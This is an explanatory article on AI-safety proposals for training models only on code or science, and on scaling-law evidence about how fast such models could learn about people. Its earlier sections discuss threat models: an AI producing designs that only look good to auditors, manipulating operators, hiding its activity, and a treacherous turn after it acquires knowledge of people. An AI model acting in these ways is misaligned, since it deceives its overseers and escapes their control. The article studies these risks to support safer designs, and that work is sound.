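# How quickly models trained only on code or science learn about people from small amounts of text

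## Why does it matter how quickly a restricted model learns about people?

A restricted model is a language model trained only on certain domains, such as code or science, to limit what it learns about people. Several writers on AI safety have proposed building advanced AI this way, hoping that a system that knows little about people will be bad at deceiving or manipulating them. But almost any such system will still receive some human text, if only in code comments or users' instructions. The strength of this safeguard therefore depends partly on how much of that text the system needs to understand people. No published study seems to measure that amount directly. The nearest evidence comes from experiments run for other purposes, such as those on models that learned code first and English later.

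### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it),

so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction lowers the loss.

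Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens. The model isn't told which facts to learn, and picks up whatever helps it predict the text. For example, tracking what the detective has found out helps it predict the next line of a detective novel, and tracking which variable holds which value helps it predict the next line of a sorting routine. Leaving out novels, news and forums could therefore keep a model from learning much about people, but it might not, because some of what helps with novels may also help with code.

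A pretrained model can keep learning in several ways. Continued pretraining continues the original training on billions of tokens of new text. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but uses a comparatively small set of examples. In-context learning changes no weights. The model does a task using examples or information in its prompt, the text it receives at the time of use, and doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that trained on no real text, only on sequences with generic statistical structure, and infers what it knows of natural language from the prompt alone. The result concerns language, and a model could learn English grammar this way without learning much about the people who speak it.

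### The proposals

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for AI that does not model people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human models" to mean models of what people want or how they think, which a system usually learns from what people say, do and approve of. Most practical safety research relied on such models, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on designs without them.

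Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people check the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the people checking its work, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, which can be easier to produce than a sound one. Kumar and Garrabrant put this in terms of mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information the AI's outputs share with the human judgement that checks them, the less independent the check is. They compared such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They also conceded that the problem never goes away entirely, because developers who reject flawed designs and debug the system are still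 slowly selecting for designs that fool them.

Their other main argument is that bugs are more dangerous in a system that models people well. A good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier to find holes in a secure system, hide one's activity and manipulate the operators. In their words, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." They also found a faulty system less frightening if it optimised something abstract, like puzzle solving, than if its goal referred to human preferences, because someone could get the sign of the goal wrong. They also worried that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they thought human modelling raised this second risk only slightly.

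Kumar and Garrabrant came closest to specifying a training set when they remarked that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In 2020, Evan Hubinger described a more definite proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computation, to make sure that this computation dealt with nothing else.

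Hubinger hoped that a STEM AI could not trick people nearly as well as a model with a rich picture of human behaviour. He thought that the best STEM AIs, pushed to the limit, would probably have goals at odds with humans, so their safety would have to come from never considering anything outside their field. He noted that even a model that thinks only about science might create other models that think about more. He also thought that a STEM AI could be worth a great deal for protein folding alone, but that it could not help align other AI systems with people, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people.

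Hubinger's proposal depends less on learning speed than the other, because it also uses transparency tools. If the tools work, overseers will notice that a model has begun to reason about people, however quickly it learned to. The other proposal restricts the dataset but has no such tools, so it depends entirely on the model learning about people slowly.

Later proposals differ in what developers would withhold. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano suggested that a model which cannot easily predict what a human would say might answer questions honestly instead. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes removing only documents about the model's own workings and about methods for catching misaligned AI, arguing that this would sacrifice almost no general ability. *We should train frontier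 AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* proposes having existing models invent an entire world and training the new model on that. Its operators would then supply only the facts about the real world that it needs for the job, in the prompt. Known commercial practice is closer to the narrow filtering in the 2023 proposal. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download), "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). A model without that knowledge can still know a great deal about people.

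### How human text gets in

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* quotes a strict test for restricted data from the researcher known as davidad. He says developers should train only on inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where "octopus minds" with a different chemistry and different physics had built the AI. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself passes this test, but almost no human writing does.

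Code contains information about people, some of it less obvious than the rest. A programmer's comment might read "ugly hack, client is furious, take out before Friday's demo", which contains a deadline, an emotion and an attempt to hide something. Issue threads, where programmers report faults and argue over repairs, contain apologies, impatience and attempts at persuasion. A developer can remove the comments and threads, but the program itself can still describe people's lives, as a payroll system does with fields for date of birth, salary and next of kin.

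Scientific papers also contain information about people. The acknowledgements of *Language and Experience* (2025), a paper on computational models of social learning, name the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, Intel, the US National Science Foundation and an artificial intelligence programme of the Department of the Air Force. They also include a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not official policy. A reader who knew nothing about society could infer from this one paragraph that governments and companies pay for research, that armed forces are interested in AI, and that institutions prefer not to be held responsible for the work they fund. The appendices include the researchers' instructions to human participants.

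Kumar and Garrabrant noted that information about people leaks into training data through the choice of problems as well as through stray remarks. Someone chose each problem for a reason, so the choice reveals something about that person's motives. A transit problem, for example, is about moving people around, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer.

A restricted model receives more text after pretraining. An operator has to tell it what to do, usually in ordinary language, and may explain who wants the result and why. Developers normally fine-tune a model to follow instructions by training it on examples that people wrote or rated. In use, the model may process messages, files and web pages, and developers may later train it on records of that use.

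Human oversight also adds information about people. In a conversation published in 2021 with Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that grades contain much more information about how people think when they cover how a model reached its results as well as the results themselves. Grades of results alone can be fairly independent of human nature. Shah agreed, and guessed that feedback on a model's reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, while adding about one per cent to a system for sales or marketing. The guess still illustrates a trade-off, because careful supervision is one of the larger sources of human information in the systems that start with the least.

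A small proportion of the training data can also be a large amount of text. If a developer pretrained a model on one trillion tokens of code and papers, and 0.1% of those tokens were in passages about people, the model would read a billion tokens about people. That is as much text as over 7,000 novels of about 130,000 tokens each, but it would be in short fragments, without a novel's connected description of why people act as they do.

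### What counts as knowledge about people

Knowledge about people can be divided into facts about society, patterns in how people behave, and the ability to reason about what someone believes, wants or feels. A model could have one of these without the others.

A model can learn a fact about society, such as that the US government pays for some scientific research, from a single line of acknowledgements. Regularities in behaviour, such as many people's preference for a sure fifty dollars over an even chance of a hundred, are harder to learn from one line. Psychologists find them by giving many people the same choices, and a model can learn from the records. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that its developers fine-tuned on data from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur matches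 human responses more closely than Llama 3.1 does, so it learned some regularities from the experiments that Llama 3.1 had not learned in ordinary pretraining, despite all the human text that pretraining includes. The study also tested whether Centaur could predict how people respond when they try to understand a program, and found signs that what it had learned carries over.

To reason about minds, a model has to keep what a person believes separate from the facts. If Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a shelf, the model should say that Anna will look in the drawer. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on what a main character knows, and argues that a model deserves credit for this ability only if it does equally well whether or not the character knows the truth. Otherwise, a model that always names the true location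 would look competent in every story where Anna saw Ben move the keys.

The distinction matters for safety because different harms require different knowledge. A system needs facts to work out which organisation runs the data centre, but it can't talk one of the engineers there out of a precaution without some idea of what that engineer believes and fears.

### The dispute over speed

One side of the argument holds that a restriction protects nothing if a few documents can undo it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made a version of this case in *UnUnlearning*, about unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. In their example, a model has lost the concept of a tiger but still knows what a cat is, and still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about other things, such as zebras. A user can restore the concept by describing a tiger in the prompt as a big striped cat. The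 argument also covers knowledge that developers withheld from the start, because perfect unlearning would leave a model exactly like one that never saw the data. *UnUnlearning* concludes that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

The argument is sound, but Shumailov and colleagues gave worked examples and no measurements, and the tiger is a favourable case. One sentence is enough to reintroduce it because the model still has all the concepts needed to describe it. It is much less clear whether a model that has read only code has the concepts needed to describe a person. It may have nothing that corresponds to shame. But a program in which one process acts on an out-of-date copy of a file has much the same structure as the story of Anna's keys, and a model that handles such programs well might need little more than a few names to apply the pattern to people.

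Shah gave a different reason for pessimism in the 2021 conversation. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than humans could not carry out a "treacherous turn" if it knew nothing about people. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it can succeed at something its overseers would have stopped. But he thought the restricted approach became the more frightening option for much more capable systems. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including the people in it. It could learn about them very quickly and then act. Garrabrant did not dispute this. He answered that he did not want to rely on restricted systems forever, and that in a sense they postpone the problem. He hoped people could use the delay to obtain some technology, such as reliable brain scanning, that would help them solve it. If restricted systems do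 provide such a delay, how quickly they learn about people helps determine how long it lasts.

One argument for even a fragile restriction is that it gains time. By 2021, Garrabrant favoured restriction mainly for a different reason, which was that it makes bad behaviour easier to see. If a system has legitimate reasons to think about people, an overseer has to distinguish honest thinking about them from manipulative thinking, and Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that reliably. If the system's job is physics, any thinking about people is a warning sign, and he believed researchers might learn to detect such thinking, perhaps with twenty years of effort. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general, so he saw less need for the restriction, but he agreed that a model is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation.

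This benefit shrinks as learning gets faster. If a model needs a hundred million tokens about people, it has to get them from outside, and its operators can look for the transfer. If a few pages are enough, the model can learn all of it from a single prompt, and only a tool that reads the model's internal computation as it runs would detect the change.

A third answer is that knowledge in a prompt is easier to control than knowledge in the weights. Operators can give the model only the facts about people that a job requires, then delete the prompt. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* proposes this as a way to get useful work from a model that knows nothing about the real world. The plan needs a model that learns well from prompts, an ability that Shumailov and colleagues regard as the weak point. Developers also can't assume that a model will have this ability. *Forget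 to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that leading unlearning methods often leave a model unable to use the removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. The study treats this as a defect and changes the methods to fix it. A model that never saw the information might not have the defect. A model that learns quickly from prompts suits the plan, provided that someone controls every prompt. The synthetic-world proposal acknowledges that anyone who stole the weights could put whatever they liked in the prompt.

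Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the plan would limit the AI's usefulness. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* had argued that careful choice of data could confine an AI with no loss of performance, and that the AI might even safely know about the human economy. Byrnes replied that this contradicts davidad's test, because intelligent octopuses would have a different economy from ours. Their clothing industry, for example, would look different underwater. He also considered an ordinary engineering goal, designing a faster computer processor. An AI working on it would need to know how present-day chip factories operate, which tools are for sale and how compilers work. It would also need a description in English of what counts as a good result, preferably with some discussion. A really general AI would go on to design the factory, buy the land, negotiate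 with suppliers and apply for permits. Byrnes thought that only a few narrow parts of all this would be the same in another universe.

Shah had made a more abstract form of the objection in reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. Each bit of information halves the range of things an AI might do, so n bits pick out one behaviour from 2ⁿ. Picking out the behaviour people want takes many bits about what they want, and an AI that has received and understood those bits knows people well. On this view, developers cannot fully restrict what an AI knows about people and also make it fully useful.

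The boxing post granted that the loss of performance might be a serious problem, but argued that it was still worth testing how much a confined AI could do. Garrabrant and Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does valuable science without any model of people. Shah would have bet against getting good scientific reasoning in general that way, because learning from humans how to reason is much easier than discovering it from nothing. Garrabrant thought it likely enough that the approach might work to deserve attention.

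Byrnes's objection implies that the speed of learning should be judged against how much human text a useful job requires. Some jobs probably require less text than would teach the model to understand people, and others more. Designing a processor requires many facts about factories and suppliers but hardly any insight into what a particular person believes. Getting the permit for the factory, however, may require guessing why an official is stalling.

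## How is the speed of learning measured?

A claim that a restricted model, one trained only on code or science, learns quickly about people needs a measure, a threshold and a baseline. The measure might be loss on unseen novels or the score on a test about what characters believe. The threshold is the result on that measure that counts as having learned. The baseline is the model whose learning speed is compared with the restricted model's.

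Two baselines are common. A from-scratch baseline starts from random weights and is trained only on the new text, so comparing it with a restricted model shows how much the earlier training on code helped. An unrestricted baseline has the same size and training budget as the restricted model but was trained on an ordinary mixture of text. The restricted model's tokens to parity is the number of tokens of new text it needs to match the unrestricted baseline on a stated measure.

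The following numbers are invented. They show the loss of two models on unseen novels as each is trained on more fiction. The restricted model has already been trained on a trillion tokens of code, while the from-scratch baseline has had no earlier training. An unrestricted baseline has a loss of 2.1 on the same novels.

| Tokens of fiction read | Restricted model | From-scratch baseline |
|---|---|---|
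| 0 | 5.1 | 10.8 |
| 10 million | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 billion | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 billion | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 billion | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The same learning curve can make a model look fast or slow, depending on the measure. After 100 million tokens, the restricted model has the same loss as the from-scratch baseline has after a billion, which looks fast. It needs 100 billion tokens to reach parity, which looks slow, but only 10 million, or about 77 novels, to close half of the original gap with the unrestricted baseline.

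The unrestricted baseline is more useful for safety because developers want to know how much text would undo the restriction. Matching an unrestricted model may be too strict a threshold, though, since a model could become dangerously good at manipulating people long before then. The from-scratch baseline can make learning look faster or slower than it is. A model that needs only 2% as much text as a from-scratch model could still need billions of tokens, and a model that gained nothing from code could still learn about people quickly if the subject is easy for any model. Most published transfer laws nevertheless use the from-scratch baseline.

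Researchers also have to decide whether to compare models trained on the same number of tokens or with the same amount of computation. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, did both. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so at equal computation a bigger model is trained on fewer tokens. The computation used to train a model with about 300 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens was enough to train one with 6.7 billion parameters on only about 150 million. A large model can therefore seem to learn quickly per token but slowly per unit of computation. Tokens are the natural unit when the restriction is on data.

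### Effective data transferred

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way to measure how much earlier training helps. The OpenAI researchers trained three groups of models to predict Python code. The first started from random weights and saw only Python. The second had already learned to predict English from 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The third had already trained on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages, such as C and Java. The researchers varied model size and the amount of Python, and trained each model until it stopped improving on Python it had not seen.

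Effective data transferred (D_T) is the extra Python that a from-scratch model would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. To measure it, the experimenter fine-tunes the pretrained model on D_F characters of Python, records its loss, and finds how much Python the from-scratch model needs to reach the same loss. Subtracting D_F from that amount gives D_T. In the invented table, a restricted model trained on 100 million tokens of fiction has a D_T of 900 million.

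Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted their results:

D_T = k(D_F)^α(N)^β

Here N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the model, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the experiments.

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

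Suppose a model with 100 million parameters has learned English and then reads a million characters of Python. The formula gives

D_T = 1.9 × 10⁴ × (10⁶)^0.18 × (10⁸)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 1,096 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸

or about 250 million characters, some 250 times the data supplied. With ten times the parameters, D_T grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or about 2.4. With ten times the Python it grows by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F drops from 250 to about 38. Pretraining helps most when new data are scarcest, which is also the situation of a restricted model that has seen only a few documents about people. Starting from the half-code mixture raises D_T in the original example to about 870 million.

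Hernandez and colleagues measured data in characters, and a token of English is about four characters long. Anyone who puts token counts into the formula with the published k will therefore overestimate D_T by a factor of about three.

The law holds only while D_F is at most a tenth of the data needed to bring the model within about 1% of its best possible loss. Within that limit, it fitted over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in the amount of Python. The example above lies inside the range, though the version with a billion parameters is near the upper end. Even within the range, the fit is approximate. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 from the measured curves, while the formula gives about 470.

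Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest at the time. They estimated that with almost no Python, such a model would do as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of it, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply that figure by 2.8. They called this speculative because it extends the formula a hundredfold in model size and 100,000-fold in data, and treats text in a prompt as if the model had trained on it.

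The advantage of larger models may not hold generally either. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to models that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The exponent on model size was negative for all six tasks, so smaller models saved relatively more data. The factor of 2.4 therefore applies to Python and shouldn't be assumed for text about people.

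*Scaling Laws for Transfer* checked whether traces of Python in its English pretraining text had made transfer look larger than it was. Before any fine-tuning, Hernandez and colleagues' larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English text. The researchers then added that much Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python had explained the original result, the equivalent amount of Python training should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so most of the transfer had come from English. Since such a small addition had a large effect, a model trained on code that was 0.3% human text could also have a considerable head start in learning about people, although nobody has repeated the check in that direction.

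### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can also hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found that their small pretrained models ended up worse than from-scratch models of the same size when Python was plentiful. The pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python that would normally be enough. The researchers called this "ossification", on the idea that pretraining sets the weights in a form that new data can't fully reshape. They had not tuned the fine-tuning settings, so better settings might have removed the effect, and they thought large models might behave differently.

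Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) saw a similar crossover in *ATLAS*, in models with two billion parameters. A model already trained on many languages did better at first when trained further on one of them, but a model trained on that language from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues did not explain the crossover.

If ossification affects code-trained models, some of them may never understand people quite as well as a model that started on human text. This would be weak protection, because the effect appears only when new text is abundant, and by then the model has learned most of what the text can teach it.

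### Is the saving specific to the subject?

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) expressed the comparison as a percentage. Their "acquisition cost" is the number of tokens a pretrained model needs to reach a fixed level of skill, divided by the number a model of the same size needs from scratch. They used a similar ratio for the programming language Rust. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual Rust documents closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

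A model may learn a subject from few tokens because earlier training taught it part of the subject, or only because that training made it quicker at learning anything. Marosi and Antal used chess to separate these possibilities. They trained models on chess without teaching them how to respond to check, then taught them either the real rule or a scrambled one, in which a fixed code replaced each correct move with another. Models starting from random weights needed almost the same number of tokens for both rules. The pretrained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so they had already learned something about the real rule from the rest of the game.

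Researchers could use the same control for a code-trained model by fine-tuning one copy on ordinary stories and another on stories whose characters follow an arbitrary but consistent psychology. If both copies learned equally fast, the model would have learned from code how to learn, but nothing about people.

### From code to English

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* measured transfer only to Python. A model trained only on code that then learns from English text transfers in the opposite direction, so the paper's coefficients may not apply. Hernandez and colleagues described α as a directed measure of how close two kinds of data are. Longpre and colleagues studied direction in human languages by estimating how much training on each of 38 languages helps a model learn each of the others. Across all pairs, the correlation between the benefit in one direction and the benefit in the other was −0.11,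 close to zero. The benefits were usually about equal when two languages shared both a script and a family. English and Python share an alphabet but not a family, so that symmetry may not extend to them.

No published scaling law seems to give the effective data transferred from code to English. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, measure other things. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models and found that adding English helped them learn code when computation was limited and hurt when it was plentiful. Another 2025 paper with the same main title measures transfer between programming languages. Peña and Herbold came closest in design by training code-focused models further on English written by software developers, with the code removed. But they left code-focused models out of their from-scratch experiments, so these models have no from-scratch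 baseline. Other studies varied the share of code in the training mixture and reported test scores, which show whether code helped but not how much English it replaced.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, measured transfer to English from strings of matching brackets, which are even further from human life. They trained models briefly on brackets and then on web text, and calculated how many steps of English each step of brackets replaced. For example, suppose a model normally needs 10,000 steps of English to reach a certain loss, but only 6,000 after 500 steps on brackets. Each bracket step would then replace (10,000 − 6,000)/500 = 8 steps of English. At one billion parameters, the bracket-trained model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to match a model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of English. Training too long on brackets made the result worse.

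Later work found similar savings. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on 2.1 million tokens of abstract sequences reduced the web text needed to reach a given loss by about 45%. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained on up to 100 billion tokens and saved at least 21 billion of them at three billion parameters. However, in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), the same procedure saved tokens in some runs and wasted them in others, depending partly on the language and on how the software split text into tokens.

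These savings are much smaller than the 250-fold figure for Python, but much of the difference comes from the amount of new data. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion characters of Python, the formula of Hernandez and colleagues gives a D_T only about twice the data supplied. For a restricted model, it would be more useful to know how much training on code or brackets helps with the first few million characters of English, but nobody has published that figure.

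### The transfer gap

The formula for D_T doesn't include the amount of pretraining, so it can't show whether ten times as much code would bring a model closer to understanding people. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula that does include it:

L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on the new data, p is the amount of pretraining, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. Barnett fitted the other numbers, and his α and β are not the same as the exponents used by Hernandez and colleagues. As p grows, A·p^(−α) shrinks towards zero, but G stays the same. G is the "transfer gap", the part of the difficulty that no amount of the same pretraining removes.

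Barnett, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters from 15 stages of its pretraining on a broad collection of text. He used five kinds of fine-tuning data in 750 runs. The fine-tuning sets were tiny, from 10 to 1,100 units, which the paper calls tokens in one place and data points in others.

| New data | Transfer gap G | Remaining loss E |
|---|---|---|
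| Invented biographies | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |

With unlimited pretraining, the formula predicts a loss of 2.47 on the invented biographies after 10 units of fine-tuning data and 1.64 after 1,000. For the mathematics papers the figures are 1.90 and 1.87, so more fine-tuning data barely helps. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote the biographies for the experiment about people in a fictional universe. The fine-tuned model's pretraining had included plenty of text about real people, but it could not have included the facts about these invented people. A model trained only on code may show the same pattern when it learns facts about society.

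A large gap between code and human text would help restriction work, because developers could keep adding code without making the model much better at understanding people. What it learned about people would depend mainly on the human text it received. If the gap were small, a larger coding run alone could erode the protection. Barnett thought bigger models might have smaller gaps, but he tested only one size. His model had also read ordinary text from the start, so none of his five gaps measures the gap between code and human text.

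A small gap doesn't always mean that the model learned the subject in pretraining. The cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, although it isn't language. Barnett's explanation was that a genome is mostly unpredictable to such a model, as its high E suggests, so the model can learn little from either kind of training. He noted that random digits would probably have a small gap too.

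Barnett's formula also differs from the older one in how the help from pretraining changes as new data accumulate. Setting his loss for a pretrained model equal to his loss for a from-scratch model gives a multiplier of ((A + G)/(A·p^(−α) + G))^(1/β), which does not depend on f, whereas Hernandez and colleagues' multiplier falls steeply as D_F grows. Their version is safer for this purpose because they trained from-scratch models and Barnett did not. For the biographies, his fitted numbers imply a loss of about 288 with no training of either kind, but a model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The gap G is therefore more useful for comparing subjects than for counting the tokens that pretraining saves.

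### When has a model learned a subject?

Both formulas use loss, which changes smoothly and is easy to fit. But loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens in a novel are easier to predict from grammar and style than from anyone's state of mind. A code-trained model's loss on fiction could therefore fall a lot just from learning punctuation and verb tenses. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how many fewer training tokens a model needs to reach the same score on a multiple-choice exam after a design change. However, its exam scores moved by two or three points between successive checks of the same model, which is enough noise to hide small differences in learning speed.

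The format of the question also affects the result. Suppose a model has to predict where Anna will look for her keys, and the right answer is "drawer" while the tempting wrong answer is "shelf". The model assigns 2% probability to "drawer", 1% to "shelf", and the rest to irrelevant words. It would get full marks on a multiple-choice test with those two options, but would almost certainly produce a different word if it had to answer freely. Its loss on the correct word is about 3.9, which is poor but much better than the 10.8 of a random guess.

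Steady progress on single tokens can look like a sudden jump in free answers, especially when the answers are long. If an answer has five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, it produces the whole answer about 3% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 77% of the time. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 models, many of them small. Free answers often scored close to zero, so the researchers instead measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer.

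The speed of learning also varies by task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned one model on 30 specialised tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model improved on some tasks after 50 examples, while on others its accuracy barely changed at first and then rose sharply. To compare tasks, Je and Raffel used the area under each curve of accuracy against data, which is larger when improvement comes early and doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicted how much data a task would need.

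Marosi and Antal found the same with withheld skills. They took pairs of models that still scored near the bottom on such a skill and tried to predict which would learn it from less data. Predictions based on the models' current scores were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions were right 85% of the time when they were based instead on how well a model that had seen the skill's data performed at the same stage of general progress as each model in the pair. A restricted model that fails every question about Anna's keys might therefore need a few thousand tokens or a few billion to start passing, and its score would give almost no indication of which.

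## What does training on code or science carry over to human language?

A model trained only on code may fail every question about people and still have learned things that help it with English. Code has recurring names, brackets that have to close and variables whose values change, and human language has counterparts of all these. In several experiments, models that first trained on code, music or abstract patterns later learned grammar better or needed less English to predict it well. Hardly any of these experiments tested whether the models also learned about people faster.

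### Skills that code and language share

The simplest skill that carries over is copying. Suppose a program defines `shipping_address` near the top, and `shipping_` appears again forty lines later. A good guess for the next token is `address`, because it followed `shipping_` last time. Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can copy this way using attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens. An "induction head" is an attention head that finds the last place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of the token that came after it. The same head works on a novel. If "Okafor" followed "Madame" on the first page, the head makes "Okafor" likely after the next "Madame", even if the model has no other information about her.

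Training on code also teaches a model to keep track of open brackets. In `print(max(a, min(b, c)))`, three brackets are still open after `c`, and the model has to predict three closing ones. English has similar nesting without the brackets. In "the letters that the man next door wrote were angry", a clause separates "letters" from its verb, "were". A model that loses track of "letters" may predict "was", because "man" is closer.

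Programs also change the value of a variable while its name stays the same. If a program sets `stock = 5`, then `stock = stock - 2`, and then prints `stock`, the output is 3. Copying the first number gives the wrong answer. A reader tracks a similar change in "Ben had five apples and gave two to Anna" to work out that Ben has three left.

Models trained on code seem to learn what programs compute as well as what they look like. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) hid the `==` in a short function that returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise, and the model filled it in correctly. When they swapped the two branches, so that the function returned false first, the model filled in `!=` instead. In longer programs, renaming local variables to `var1` and `var2` lowered performance by no more than about 4%, so the model wasn't depending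 on informative names. All these tests used code, so they don't show that the skill carries over to English.

### The English already in code

A model trained only on code still learns some English, because programmers write names and comments in it. A function might begin `def send_apology(customer, days_late)` and then call `issue_refund`. From many such functions, a model can learn that "apology", "customer", "late" and "refund" tend to occur together. It can use these associations when it is later given a letter of complaint, but functions like this don't show that an apology might be insincere.

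Developers could remove much of this English. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe methods that include deleting the comments and replacing every name with a numbered placeholder. In their example, the names `vowels` and `input_string` become `var_2` and `var_1`. They fine-tuned models on many altered versions of the same code. Changing the code's structure harmed performance more than changing its meaning, particularly on maths and coding tasks. However, all of their models had already learned English in pretraining, so they had little left to learn from names and comments. A restricted model may depend on them much more.

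Scientific papers give a larger head start than code because they consist mostly of English prose. A model trained on them would already be able to use "although" correctly and work out what "they" refers to. It would mainly lack examples of the words and situations of ordinary life.

### From Java and music to Spanish

In an early experiment, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020, *Learning Music Helps You Read*) trained LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads one token at a time, on different kinds of data, including Java code with the comments deleted. They then froze all the weights except the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and trained those embeddings on Spanish. Embeddings hold information about single words but not about how words combine, so any skill at combining them had to come from the earlier training. Each language had its own vocabulary,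 so even "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish were unrelated tokens.

They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words at Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Matching pairs that nest | 171 |
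| Matching pairs that can cross | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Converted back to loss, these figures are 6.20 for random words, 4.94 for Java and 3.96 for Spanish. Java therefore closed about 56% of the gap between a model that had seen no structure and one that had learned Spanish itself. The Java data contained only 9.5 million tokens, while the random and human-language datasets contained 100 million each. All twelve human languages still did better than Java, including Korean and Turkish, which are unrelated to Spanish. Some of that advantage may come from their larger datasets.

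Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that training on pairs of symbols that crossed freely worked just as well as training on pairs that nested. They had expected nesting to matter, since both code and music have it. The benefit may come from keeping track of an earlier symbol until its partner appears.

This experiment shows that structure carries over, but it doesn't measure how fast the models learned, because every model trained on the same Spanish data until it stopped improving. A restricted model would also have an easier task than these LSTMs, since it could change all its weights and would recognise some of the words.

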